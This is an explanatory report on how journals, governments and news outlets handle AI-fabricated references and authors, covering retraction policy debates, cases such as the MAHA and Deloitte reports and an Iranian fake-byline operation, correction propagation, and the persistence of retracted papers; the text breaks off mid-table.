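In a commentary accompanying the Lancet audit of invented references, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of JAMA and JAMA Pediatrics, argue that journals should retract any paper that contains an invented reference. According to Retraction Watch, two of their reasons are that people who agree to be authors take responsibility for the entire paper, and that retractions might lead other authors to check their references more carefully.

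David Resnik of the National Institutes of Health disagrees. He thinks the decision depends on "the role the citation plays in supporting the results of the study". Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, agrees with Resnik. He would retract a paper whose invented references are central to its conclusions, such as the one with 18. He thinks a correction is more proportionate when one or two are incidental, because many are probably honest mistakes by authors who did not check an AI tool's output.

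PLOS, a large open-access publisher, does not automatically class invented references as misconduct. Renee Hoch, its head of publication ethics, told Retraction Watch that misconduct involves intent and that institutions, not journals, decide whether it took place. A journal can leave the question of intent to the author's university and still decide what to do with the paper, because COPE allows retraction for honest error. Under COPE's 2025 guidance, a pending institutional investigation should not delay a retraction, Retraction Watch reported.

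The audit found that 91% of affected papers had only one or two invented references, which counts against Bauchner and Rivara's rule. Under that rule, journals would withdraw about 2,560 of the 2,810 papers over one or two references each. Many of those papers presumably report sound work. Withdrawing a good clinical trial because of a faulty line in its introduction is hard to reconcile with the purpose of correcting the literature.

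However, the 91% figure supports Resnik and Topaz less than it appears to. It counts references without measuring their importance, and a single invented study could be the only support for a paper's central hypothesis. The figure is probably also too high, because some papers that appear to have one invented reference may have several more among those the audit left out. The audit also flagged some real references, so journals that retracted papers based on the audit alone could withdraw up to a few hundred that have no invented references. Under either policy, someone has to check the whole reference list by hand first.

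Readers commenting on the Retraction Watch article made a better argument for the strict rule. One, a peer reviewer, wrote that an invented reference proves the authors have not read what they cite, so he does not trust the rest of the paper. The premise is correct, since nobody can read a work that does not exist. It is less clear that he should also distrust the experiments, because an author can run a careful study and then let a chatbot pad the introduction.

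Another reader replied that authors have long cited real papers that do not support their claims, often after only glancing at the abstract, and asked whether journals should retract all papers with such citations too. A third said yes, which is at least consistent. A rule for invented references alone would treat an author whose chatbot made up a paper more harshly than one whose chatbot attached the same claim to a real but irrelevant paper. The irrelevant paper may mislead readers for longer, because the link works.

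Bauchner and Rivara say only that retractions "might" make other authors more careful, and nobody seems to have tested this. In any case, publishers had acted on fewer than 2% of the affected papers by the time of the audit, and an author who expects no consequences has little reason to care whether the official penalty is a correction or a retraction.

A practical weakness of Resnik's test is that someone has to judge the role of each reference, and the authors have an interest in the answer. Retraction Watch's *University dean's attempt to correct a paper turns into a retraction* describes a similar problem with a review article that cited retracted papers. The authors proposed a correction, saying their conclusions were unaffected, but Taylor & Francis retracted the article without their agreement. The publisher's decision is easy to defend under Resnik's test because the article was a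 review, although the authors had used much the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion.

On balance, judging a reference by its role in the paper fits the purpose of retraction better, as long as the editor has checked the full reference list and someone other than the authors makes the judgement. Another commenter suggests a practical test, which is to ask whether the journal could remove the reference without affecting the argument or the validity of the results. If so, the journal can publish a correction that openly acknowledges the authors' lapse.

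### What journals have done

Disability Studies Quarterly chose retraction for a case that might have passed Topaz's test for a correction. *Editors' Introduction* (Brune, Grushkin and Nebraska Lynch, 2026) explains that, two weeks after an issue came out, a reader emailed the editors to say that an article cited the reader for something they had not written. The editors checked all 117 footnotes and found five more citations that appeared to be invented. They worked out from the article's history that the author had added all the false citations after the first round of peer review. The author confirmed using AI to produce references that would bolster the article.

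The editors thought six false references out of 117, about 5%, were enough to warrant retraction, even though references that an author adds as reinforcement sound incidental. They now require a DOI link for every citation that has one, so that copy editors can check it.

They also wrote to the six scholars whom the article had falsely cited. On 31 March 2026, the editor in chief emailed one of them, Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, to apologise and tell her about the retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). She would probably not have seen the retraction notice, because it is attached to a paper she had no reason to read. Writing six emails takes little work compared with auditing 117 footnotes, and the scholars then know what to say if the invented title turns up under their name again.

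The decision is harder when the editors wrote the paper. In May 2026 the Journal of Further and Higher Education published an editorial on academic freedom by its two editors, Anastasia Christou and Steve Lambert, and its deputy editor, Rosalind Latiner Raby. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* reports that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references cited nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors. The editorial also paraphrased a real article by Melanie Baak and colleagues but credited the passage to a paper that Brendan Cantwell, a researcher at Michigan State University, never wrote. Replacing the false reference would not have been enough, because Baak's team was also owed credit for its ideas.

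Taylor & Francis, the publisher, asked the three editors for details that would verify the references in their editorial. Their replies did not address its concerns, and it retracted the editorial on 12 November, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026). COPE normally leaves the final decision to the editor, but makes an exception for an editor who is compromised or has a conflict of interest, which clearly covers an editor judging their own editorial.

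The DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences had the same conflict. On 13 November 2025 it published a paper criticising PubPeer, with its editor-in-chief, Mohammad Abdollahi, as last author. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) found that five of the paper's 17 references did not appear to exist. One credited Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, with a Nature article he never wrote. Three others had incorrect DOIs or links. Abdollahi said the problems arose because two of the authors had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes.

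Within a week the journal added an editor's note stating that the editor-in-chief was aware of "concerns" and would take appropriate action. Nearly a year later the journal had still not updated the article, Retraction Watch reported on 4 November in *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn't updated article with fake reference* (2026). Eight of the article's 17 references were invented or had faulty links, a larger share than in the editorial that Taylor & Francis retracted about two months after Retraction Watch's first report.

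Ownership may explain part of the difference. Springer Nature publishes the journal on behalf of Tehran University of Medical Sciences, and Maria Hodges, a publishing director at Springer Nature, described a complex case involving "a journal that is owned by an external party". But the journal could have published an expression of concern from the start, which would have given readers more information than a note about unspecified concerns.

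Two other cases show how uneven the remedies are. Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references* reports that Biology of Sport, a Polish journal, will correct papers by its editor-in-chief, Piotr Zmijewski, who denied using AI and said he would fix the references. The British Educational Research Association retracted 19 articles from its main journal. Stephen Vainker, who had reported many of the problems, complained in *BERA's delusional, self-serving retraction statement* that one paper with 21 fake references had taken nine months to retract. He told Times Higher Education that the association was privately aiming to retract about 40 articles and that many more needed action.

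### Replacing an official report

Government reports have no journal editor, and the body that publishes a report can replace the file at the same address. In two cases from 2025, the publishers gave readers different amounts of information in the new version.

On 29 May 2025 the news site NOTUS reported that the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health cited seven papers that did not exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist listed as first author of one of them, told NOTUS that neither she nor her colleagues had been involved with any such paper. The fact-checking site PolitiFact says instead that four of the seven had nonexistent titles and that the report misrepresented the findings of the other three. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, attributed the problems to "formatting issues".

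The White House posted a new version the same day. It replaced five of the seven citations with completely different ones and two with real studies by the same authors, according to *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025). *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* (Dyer, 2025) reports that the White House at first tracked and noted its changes, but that the revisions introduced new errors. It also reports that several researchers whose studies were correctly named said their work did not support the report's conclusions.

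Swapping the references treats an invented source as a clerical error. If a claim rested on a study that turns out not to exist, the claim itself should be in doubt. Looking for a new study to support it starts from the conclusion, and a hurried search is likely to produce misused references. Georges Benjamin, head of the American Public Health Association, thought the MAHA report was beyond repair and said "it should be junked at this point", according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*.

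The other report, by the consulting firm Deloitte for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, examined the system that automatically penalises job seekers who miss their obligations. The department published it in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, then told the press that it was full of fabricated references. According to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025), the report included three nonexistent academic works and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The quotation matters more than the nonexistent works because the report was about whether a system of penalties was working properly.

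Deloitte's revised report appeared on the department's website on a Friday in early October, just before a long weekend in much of Australia. Unlike the White House, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI system, Azure OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). But its label understated the other changes. Infinity Compliance's *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, which draws on a Guardian article, quotes the label as describing a "small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Tadros and Karp found more than a dozen deletions and a rewritten reference list.

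HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that, according to letters released later, Deloitte did not at first tell the department that AI was behind the errors, and then wrongly claimed to have done so. Deloitte apologised in a letter of 14 October and refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the original contract value, according to CFO Dive.

The White House acted much faster, while Deloitte gave readers a better explanation, though nearly three months after publication. Deloitte's version is more useful because the firm told readers that AI had been involved, which gave them a reason to check the remaining references. In both cases, readers need a copy of the original to see exactly what changed. Keeping the old version online beside the new one, with a list of changes, would have taken almost no effort.

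### What a retraction does to readers

Publications that hesitate to retract often fear losing readers' trust. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his colleagues tested this in an experiment. *The Corrections Dilemma*, by Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, describes the experiment in detail.

Researchers recruited 2,862 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them all a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for ISIS. The story was based on a real case in which the CBC and The New York Times, in its podcast "Caliphate", both relied on this man and later retracted their reporting when his account proved unreliable. The error is therefore closer to an invented source than to a misspelt name.

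The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of a second feed. The first didn't mention the story. In the second, the CBC admitted that its reporting "fell short of our standards", and in the third, a critic asked why news organisations had published such an unreliable source. The last two contained both messages, in opposite orders. Participants rated the accuracy of the claim and their trust in the CBC on four-point scales, before and after the second feed. The table shows the effect of each version compared with the first.

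| What participants saw | Accuracy of belief | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| The CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| The critic's question | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, retraction first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, critic first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

Among participants who saw nothing further, 63% still thought the claim at least somewhat accurate. The critic's question reduced that to 53%, and the retraction to 19%. The loss of trust was small by comparison. The fall of 0.11 is equivalent to about one participant in nine moving down a single step. When the two outcomes are standardised for comparison, the retraction's effect was 0.91 on belief and 0.12 on trust.

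The researchers call this a dilemma, because an outlet loses a little trust by informing its readers. For AI fabrications, the size of that loss depends on who finds the mistake. Readers, rival reporters or the people misquoted exposed most of the known newspaper cases, so the outlets had already lost some trust. Participants who saw the critic and then the retraction reported 0.08 points less trust than those who saw only the critic, but the accuracy of their beliefs was 0.41 higher. An outlet that has already been caught therefore has little to gain by staying quiet.

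When nobody outside the publication has noticed the fabrication, though, editors have an incentive to stay silent. An editor who discovers an invented expert in an old article can lose 0.11 points by admitting it and none by keeping quiet. The temptation is greatest with invented people, where a notice may be readers' only chance of learning the truth.

Two results were unexpected. The two messages together improved accuracy less than the retraction alone, perhaps because the critic's question weakened the admission or confused people. The retraction hurt the CBC most among participants with the highest trust in the news media, who are presumably the readers an outlet most wants to keep.

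The experiment was limited to one obscure story and an outlet that few Americans know well, and it measured opinions immediately afterwards. The CBC's message was a plain admission while the critic only asked questions, so part of the gap between them comes from the wording rather than the speaker. No participant read a routine correction or anything that mentioned AI, and knowing that AI was involved might make readers more or less forgiving. Freitag and colleagues also cite an earlier Swedish experiment in which a correction did not increase trust, but the error there concerned the cost of a water park.

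### What a good notice contains

Nancy Chescheir, who chairs COPE, told Retraction Watch that some notices say little more than that "this paper has been retracted". The guidance for journals and the research on news corrections suggest that a notice about fabricated content should contain:

- the invented item and its place in the piece. "Corrections to references" does not tell readers that the cited works never existed.
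- the true version, with enough detail to replace the false one. News Co/Lab's review found that a strong alternative explanation makes a correction more effective, and that repeating the falsehood can help people remember it. For a false quotation, the notice can identify the invented words briefly and quote the real ones at greater length.
- the cause, including the tool and the check that nobody made.
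- what else the editor examined, and the result. The editors of Disability Studies Quarterly could tell readers that they had looked at all 117 footnotes.
- the name of the person who reported the problem, if they agree. COPE's 2025 guidance allows this, and it also tells other readers that reporting an error can work.
- a date and a full citation or link to the original, on a page that anyone can read without paying.

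The cause of the error is the part of a notice most likely to embarrass the publication, and often the most useful to other editors. A newsroom that reads "the reporter relied on an AI summary" can check its own AI summaries, whereas "an earlier version contained an error" gives it nothing to act on.

COPE asks journals to publish a notice as soon as the editor is convinced that an article is seriously flawed, but sets no deadline because the time editors need to decide varies widely. Andrew Grey, a University of Auckland researcher whose work has led to many retractions, finds this too vague and thinks the notice should follow within a few weeks of the decision. His deadline would apply only after the editor has decided, when no further investigation is needed, so it would not help in a case like DARU's, where a year has passed without any public decision. By publishing an early expression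 of concern, the journal could at least tell readers which references are in doubt while they wait.

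## Getting a correction to every outlet that ran the piece

A notice on the original page reaches only the people who open that page. If a wire service or features syndicate supplied the piece, many other outlets have their own copies, and someone has to correct each one separately.

### How one story becomes many copies

The two largest wire services, the Associated Press (AP) and Reuters, supply stories to news organisations around the world. Staff at a subscribing outlet usually paste the text into their own content management system, the software that runs a news site. This lets them cut the story and fit it to their software and house style, as the journalism site Poynter (2018) explains. But the pasted text is not linked to the wire service's version, so if AP changes a sentence, the subscriber's page stays the same until someone there edits it by hand.

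When a wire service's subscribers publish a story, others may copy it from them. A portal such as Yahoo may carry it, a newspaper with the same owner as the subscriber may reuse it, and a blogger may quote it. The wire service knows who its subscribers are, but it may not know who took the story from them.

The newspapers that printed the "Heat Index" guide could not recall the printed copies, so they could only tell readers afterwards that most of the recommended books did not exist. According to the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Memory holes and permanent errors*, a white paper on news archives, someone who read a mistaken story on Monday was unlikely to see Tuesday's correction. Readers who saw both often could not work out what the newspaper was correcting.

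### Poynter's count of uncorrected AP stories

Poynter counted the corrections on AP's website from 20 January to 19 February 2018 and found 149, about five a day. AP was publishing some 2,000 stories a day, so it corrected roughly one in 400. For more than half of the 149, Poynter found the uncorrected original still online on other sites, including CBS News, the Chicago Tribune and U.S. News & World Report.

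A July 2017 AP story about the unsolved murder of Pavel Sheremet, a journalist killed by a car bomb in 2016, reported that another Ukrainian journalist, Volodymyr Volovodyuk, had been beaten to death in June 2017. Volovodyuk had survived the attack, and AP corrected the story six days later, stating both the error and the truth. More than seven months after the correction, Poynter found the original still on the websites of The Seattle Times, The Providence Journal, the Journal Star in Peoria, Illinois, ABC News, Fox News, Voice of America and three local broadcasters.

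AP had followed its own rules, which require it to label a correction as a correction, not a "recast" or a "fix". But after six days, editors at the subscribing outlets had presumably moved on to other news and had no reason to reopen a story about Sheremet.

Poynter's figure does not show how careless subscribers are, because it counts a story as uncorrected if even one old copy survives. Suppose that 14 outlets run each story and that each outlet, independently of the others, applies 95% of the corrections it receives. The share of stories with at least one uncorrected copy would be

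1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

or just over half. Fairly conscientious subscribers could therefore produce Poynter's result, although the nine sites still carrying the Volovodyuk error suggest that many were less careful than that. For the person in the story it makes little difference, since a search engine may bring up the one page that nobody fixed.

The count is almost nine years old and covers one month at one agency, so the share today could be higher or lower. It also includes only errors that AP had found and admitted.

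### Who has to fix the copies

John Daniszewski, AP's editor at large for standards, told Poynter that AP must issue corrections promptly and that news organisations are responsible for applying them. If they care about accuracy, he said, it is their job to get the correction to everybody who saw or used the original.

This is partly because only The Seattle Times can edit its own website. But Daniszewski's rule depends on an editor at every outlet reading about five AP corrections a day and checking each one against what the outlet has published. Small newsrooms, which buy wire stories because they lack the staff to cover distant events, are probably the least able to do this.

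Columbia Journalism Review's *Scrubbing Away Their Sins* (2008) sets a higher standard, under which the organisation that made the mistake should try to spread the correction to every site that repeated it. This seems the better rule for fabricated content, because a subscriber's editor cannot tell from a pasted story that a quotation is invented, while the supplier knows which words are false. The subscriber still has to make the change, but the supplier should have to notify it directly.

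An outlet that hears about a news agency's retraction can still handle it badly. In November 2008 the Press Association, a British news agency, reported a Welsh couple's claim that CNN had endangered them during the Mumbai attacks by broadcasting where they were. CNN found nothing in its broadcasts to support this, and the agency retracted the story. Wales Online, which had run it, replaced its copy with a blank page and published a correction at another address under the headline "Lynne and Kenneth Shaw". The site's archive search still returned the original story but not the correction.

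### Silent edits and what archives keep

Journalists use the term "scrubbing" for changing or deleting false text on a site without telling readers. The Reynolds paper cites a survey of 665 magazines, published in 2010, in which 45% said they corrected factual errors online without alerting readers. It also cites a study of 15 major newspapers, in which eight had no corrections section on their websites and seven did not link corrections to the original articles.

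Correcting an article without a notice does the most harm when other outlets have copied it. Readers who open the corrected page at least get accurate text, but the outlets that copied the earlier version never learn that it needs fixing.

Even a single newspaper can correct an error in print and leave it on its own website. The Kansas City Star once attributed to the historian Doris Kearns Goodwin a joke about the phrase "team of rivals" that the satirist Andy Borowitz had made up. The newspaper published a correction, but the invented quotation was still in the online article when Columbia Journalism Review wrote about it.

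Commercial databases, which researchers and reporters use to search old newspapers, hold their own copies of stories. When The New York Times corrects an online story, it sends database companies a new version to replace the old one. The Los Angeles Times did the same when the Reynolds paper appeared, but only one database, Factiva, carried its online stories.

Even the Times's system had gaps. In 2003 it published a list of corrections to stories by Jayson Blair, a reporter who had fabricated and plagiarised material. In 2007 a journalism review reported that the ProQuest database still carried Blair's stories without the editor's notes. The Reynolds researcher looked again in December 2016, 13 years after the corrections, and found more stories without the notes, including one with an invented quotation from a Queens College professor who had told the Times he never said the words.

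The Internet Archive takes snapshots of web pages, and it shows the old version of a corrected article until its software visits the page again or someone asks for a new capture. The old snapshots also let outsiders see what a publication removed.

Newspapers disagree about whether to change an article's text when they correct it. The New York Times replaces the false words and adds a notice. The Los Angeles Times leaves the original text alone and relies on a notice to warn readers of the error. This preserves the record, but people who copy a story often leave out the notice. In 2004 The Washington Post put a correction about Senator Mark Dayton in a separate box low on the page, and the Omaha World-Herald and the Drudge Report, a news aggregator, repeated the story without the correction. Removing an invented quotation from the article and explaining the change in a notice at the top is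 safer. A link to the original version would keep it available to anyone studying the case.

### The "Bogus Bylines" columns

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts run from Iran. It called the operation "Bogus Bylines". The operators invented seven authors, most of them presented as American freelancers, and placed almost 100 articles under their names. According to Mina's *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026), they gave ChatGPT a draft and a publication's submission guidelines, approved its revisions, and had it write a covering email to the editor.

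The columns' authors were fabricated. Many of the columns criticised the war that the United States and Israel were fighting with Iran, and Mina points out that their arguments were not necessarily false. An outlet correcting such a column therefore had to tell readers that its named author was fabricated, but could leave the opinions unchanged.

The Washington Post traced how one column reached print through a supplier, in a report that the Ukrainian site InternetUA published in translation. PeaceVoice, a small liberal think tank in Oregon that had sent material to the Port St. Joe Star for years, offered the Florida weekly a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins". David Adlerstein, the publisher, seldom runs PeaceVoice columns because his readers are mostly conservative, but he found this one thoughtful and not a harsh attack on President Trump. Because he knew the supplier, he saw no need to check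 who Hoskins was. The author's photograph was also AI-generated.

Warnings about these authors existed before the Star published Hoskins's column in September, but they did not reach the people who needed them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had removed Hoskins's Instagram account in August, according to Mina. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that the name "Michael Harrison", another of the seven, came up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. A social media company has no routine way to tell a weekly newspaper in Florida that one of its contributors is fake.

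After OpenAI's report, the outlets acted at different speeds. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, had published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. On the day of the report, NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that the site had taken down the author pages, while Hoskins's posts were still up on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, in a community section where anyone can post without prior staff review. Both outlets later told the Post that they had removed the articles. PeaceVoice tightened its existing ban on AI-written material after OpenAI contacted it. The Post's report does not mention what the Star did with its copy.

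A fake writer's author page is the quickest list of everything they published on the site, so removing it first, without saving a copy, makes the remaining articles harder to find. A notice would also help the other contributors at Daily Kos. Its founder, Markos Moulitsas, told the Post that members already accuse each other of being bots when they disagree, and naming the fake account would at least settle one of those suspicions.

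Apart from PeaceVoice's column, the operators seem mostly to have pitched or posted articles directly. Most of the outlets therefore had no common supplier, such as a wire service, that could send them all a correction. OpenAI probably had the fullest list of outlets, because it could see the accounts that had prepared the articles. The outlets depended on its investigation and on the reporters who followed it up.

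### Ways to make corrections travel

Poynter considers more fact-checking and tighter editing the most effective solution, but also the most expensive. It suggests three cheaper ones.

Outlets could embed wire stories in their pages, as they embed YouTube videos. The text would stay on the wire service's server, so a correction there would change every embedded copy at once. A single correction would then have fixed the Volovodyuk error on all nine sites. But outlets could not edit the story, and embedding does nothing for print, as Daniszewski noted. Embedding would also spread silent edits, since a wire service that changed its story without a notice would change it that way on every outlet's site.

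A "partial embed" would leave the pasted text under the outlet's control but add code that checks a central server for a correction and, if there is one, puts a disclaimer on the page. This suits fabricated content better because an outlet could shorten a story and still receive the warning. The disclaimer would not appear if pasting stripped out the code, an editor copied only the words, or a database stored only the text. Even if it did appear, an editor would still have to remove the false passage.

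Ben Welsh, then data editor at the Los Angeles Times, pointed out that publishers have no standard format for corrections. Digital photographs can carry their date and location in fields that any archive can read, but corrections have nothing similar. The Reynolds paper suggests that Google or Facebook could create such a format, because publishers already label their stories the way Google wants in order to get traffic. It adds that Facebook could alert people who had clicked on an article that was later corrected. Publishers would have less incentive to label their mistakes, however, because doing so would gain them few readers, if any.

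Poynter's last proposal is a button on every wire story that lets readers and subscribers report a problem to the wire service, which would see all the reports together. This could have helped in a case like the invented Poilievre quotation, where a reader raised the problem on Bluesky but the reporter did not see it. It would help much less with invented people, because usually nobody recognises the mistake.

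A syndicate's licence could also require it to notify every customer within a day of confirming a fabrication, and require each customer to reply with a link to a published notice. A customer that only had to prove removal could comply by blanking the page, as Wales Online did. A syndicate may be reluctant to enforce such a term against a newspaper that pays it every month. The term would also cover only licensed customers, so it would not have reached the sites that accepted articles directly from the Iranian operators.

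None of these measures would cover every copy. Embedding and the partial embed work best for online wire stories, and contract terms are more useful for print supplements such as the "Heat Index". If a fake author sold or gave pieces to unconnected outlets, someone has to contact each outlet.

### Notifying the other outlets, step by step

The organisation that supplied the piece should do this work. If there was no supplier, it falls to whichever outlet confirms the fabrication first.

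1. Save the original text, headline, byline, photograph and address before changing anything, along with the author's page and emails. This step fails when an alarmed editor deletes the article first, because the later searches need its exact words.

2. Publish the notice at the original address, because other editors need a page to link to and a statement they can quote. A notice on a separate page is of little use to them.

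3. List everyone who has the piece. Licence and delivery records show who received it, but not always who ran it. Searches for distinctive phrases find copies that the records miss, although they can fail when an outlet has rewritten the text, as the Iranian operators did for each publication. A byline search works well for "Ervin B. Hoskins" and badly for "Alice Johnson", a name that many real writers must share. An editor who relied on it could end up accusing one of them. Translations are also easy to miss. InternetUA spells Hoskins's name in Cyrillic, and in two different ways within one article.

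4. Write to a named person at each outlet, separately from the normal feed of stories. The message should give the address of that outlet's copy, the false words, the true version if there is one, and the change requested. A correction sent through the feed competes with about 2,000 other AP stories a day. A personal message can also fail if it goes to the editor who chose the story and that editor has left, so it should go to the standards or corrections desk as well.

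5. Ask each outlet to pass the message on to anyone it supplied. Reuters once published a story, based on a single tweet from an unverified account, about an Eritrean Olympian whose relative had supposedly been kidnapped for ransom. It took the story down after Poynter asked about it, but a Yahoo site still carried a copy. This step often fails because each outlet assumes that the original publisher has told everyone.

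6. If the author or an expert in the piece is invented, warn publications that have not run anything by that person. Fake contributors pitch widely, and the next editor may be about to accept a column. The sender should say only what the checks established, because "we could not verify this person" is much easier to defend than "this person does not exist".

7. Ask the databases to replace their copies or attach the notice, and ask the Internet Archive to capture the corrected page. The Blair stories in ProQuest show that a publisher cannot assume the replacement has worked. Someone should search the database afterwards for the invented words. Scientific databases have their own systems for this, with their own gaps.

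8. Print the correction in any newspaper that printed the piece, in the section where it appeared if possible. Some readers will still miss it, particularly those who bought only that issue.

9. Search again after a week and after a month, and write to the outlets that have not replied. This is probably the easiest step to skip, because by then the editor who found the fabrication has other work. Publishing a list of the outlets that have corrected their copies, and of those that have not, may persuade some of the rest to act. It also shows readers which copies still contain the fabrication.

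## What stays in circulation after a scientific retraction

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice and usually stamps its own copy. It cannot edit the papers that cite the retracted one, the databases that list it, the Wikipedia pages that rely on it or the copies people have downloaded. Journals still have an advantage over newspapers, because most papers have a DOI and several indexes record retractions. Researchers have used those records to count what stays in circulation.

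Journals retracted most of the papers in these counts for reasons unrelated to AI, such as falsified data, plagiarism and honest error, and many of the retractions came before ChatGPT existed. The counts are still a good guide to how widely a notice about AI-fabricated content is likely to spread, because it has to pass through the same indexes.

### Citations before and after the notice

In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) found 169,434 citations to the 7,813 papers that PubMed, the US index of biomedical research, listed as retracted in August 2020. On average, each paper had about 13 citations from before the year of its retraction, 3 from that year and 6 from later years. Nearly 60% of the citations therefore came from authors who could not yet have known about the retraction.

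The longer a journal takes to retract a paper, the more of these citations build up. In Hsiao and Schneider's data, 55% of retractions came within two years of publication. The usual delay is probably longer, because a paper from 2019 could be on a 2020 list only if its journal had acted quickly. One paper retracted in 2020 dated from 1975. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses more recent data, up to October 2024, and reports a median delay of 1,926.5 days, about five years and three months. That figure covers only retracted papers that Wikipedia cites, which are probably better known and older than most. Journals that retracted papers over invented references in 2026 often did so within months, but retractions that will take five years are not in the record yet.

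Hsiao and Schneider also studied how authors cited a paper after the year it was retracted. They collected 13,252 such citations, each a sentence or a table cell, from open-access articles. A program searched each citation and the five sentences on either side for words beginning "retract" or "withdr", and checked whether the article also cited the retraction notice. The researchers then read every hit to remove false matches such as "withdrawal symptoms". Only 722 of the citations (5.4%) came from an article that acknowledged the retraction. The true share could be slightly higher, because the search might have missed wording such as "has since been discredited".

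The share of citations that acknowledge a retraction was much the same in the 1990s. Hsiao and Schneider cite a 1999 study by Budd and colleagues, which found that 142 of 1,893 citations (7.5%) to 235 retracted medical papers acknowledged the retraction. Bakker (2025) put the figure at about 5% in a presentation to the US National Academies, *NISO’s Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*. The studies used different methods, so the drop from 7.5% means little, but there is no sign that online publishing has raised the share.

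Citing a retracted paper is not always a mistake. Of the 722 citations that acknowledged the retraction, 62 used the paper as an example of bad science and 35 explained why a review had excluded it. Failing to mention a retraction does the most harm when the later author relies on the result. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Illinois who co-wrote much of this research, traced citations of a 2005 trial that reported that omega-3 fatty acids helped patients with chronic lung disease. The journal retracted it in 2008 because of falsified data. According to *Retracted scientific paper persists in new citations, study finds* (2021), 96% of the 112 later citations that she could read in context did not mention the retraction. More than 41% of those citations described the trial in detail, which suggests that their authors were using it as evidence. Citations usually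 fall after a retraction, but here they rose, perhaps because there were few other trials on the question to cite.

A retracted result can also reach clinical advice. The 2021 report by Schneider and colleagues describes a fraudulent trial that reported two blood pressure drugs worked better together than either alone. The Lancet retracted it in 2009. In 2014 a Cochrane review used the trial's published data without mentioning the retraction, and clinical guidelines in the UK and Australia drew on that review. A doctor who reads one of the guidelines would have to check the review's sources to find the retracted trial, and has no particular reason to do so.

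Publicity makes a large difference to whether later citations mention a retraction. The Lancet fully retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism in 2010, and 72% of the citations from 2011 to 2018 noted the retraction. A paper retracted over a few invented references is unlikely to get as much publicity.

Most retracted papers attract few later citations. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew 400 retracted papers at random and found 397 of them in the open index OpenAlex. Just over half, 212, had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had one such citation, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 total. OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 as retracted, so an author who checked there today would nearly always see that a paper had been retracted.

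### Databases that disagree

Authors who check different sources may get different answers about whether a paper has been retracted. *Assessing the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources* (Schneider, Lee and colleagues, 2023) combined the retraction lists of Crossref, Retraction Watch and two large subscription indexes, Scopus and Web of Science. Of the 49,924 publications on the combined list, only 1,593 (3%) were marked as retracted in all four sources.

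That 3% makes the problem look worse than it is, because a database cannot mark a paper it does not include. A better measure of disagreement is the 10,512 publications (21%) that at least one source marked as retracted and another did not. Scopus did worst, with no mark on 32% of the items it covered that at least one source listed as retracted, compared with 7% for Crossref and 4% for Web of Science.

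Some entries were not retracted papers. The researchers examined 201 by hand and found 115 retracted publications and 59 retraction notices. NISO, a US standards body, points out that some publishers give a notice the same DOI as the paper it retracts, so a program that reads only the DOI cannot distinguish the notice from the paper.

The comparison used data from April 2023. Salami, McCumber and Schneider (2024) note in *Reassessment of the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources* that journals retracted more than 10,000 publications in 2023, mostly late in the year, so the lists have grown a great deal since. The same researchers also compared 11 databases covering 85,392 items and again found low agreement, according to the abstract Price (2024) reproduces in *Research Article*.

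A database may list a retracted paper without marking it as retracted. Hsiao and Schneider cite a study of how publishers and databases displayed about 150 retracted papers. PubMed labelled every one, and the health database CINAHL labelled none. On publishers' own sites, 12% of the PDFs had no label.

### Wikipedia

Shi and colleagues measured how long retracted papers stay on English Wikipedia without a warning. They found 833 retracted papers cited on 900 pages, for a total of 1,181 paper-page pairs. In 336 pairs, the editor who added the citation had mentioned the retraction. The other 845 needed repair, 608 because an editor had cited the paper before its retraction and 237 because an editor had cited it afterwards with no warning in the text. The researchers suspect that some editors never see the publisher's warning because they work from previously saved PDFs or copy references from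 other papers.

A citation counted as corrected only if an editor had removed it or added a warning to the main text. By October 2024, editors had removed 464 citations and added warnings to 103, while 278 (33%) remained uncorrected. The median time to correction was 1,344 days (3.68 years), measured from when the paper was both cited on the page and retracted, so this excludes the journal's delay in retracting. The median was 228 days in the physical sciences but 1,846 days in the health sciences, where an outdated claim could do the most damage.

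Shi and colleagues used a survival model to find out what shortened the wait. This kind of model can include citations that nobody had corrected by the end of the study. It produces hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that, at a given moment, uncorrected citations with a certain feature are being corrected at twice the rate of those without it.

| Feature | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
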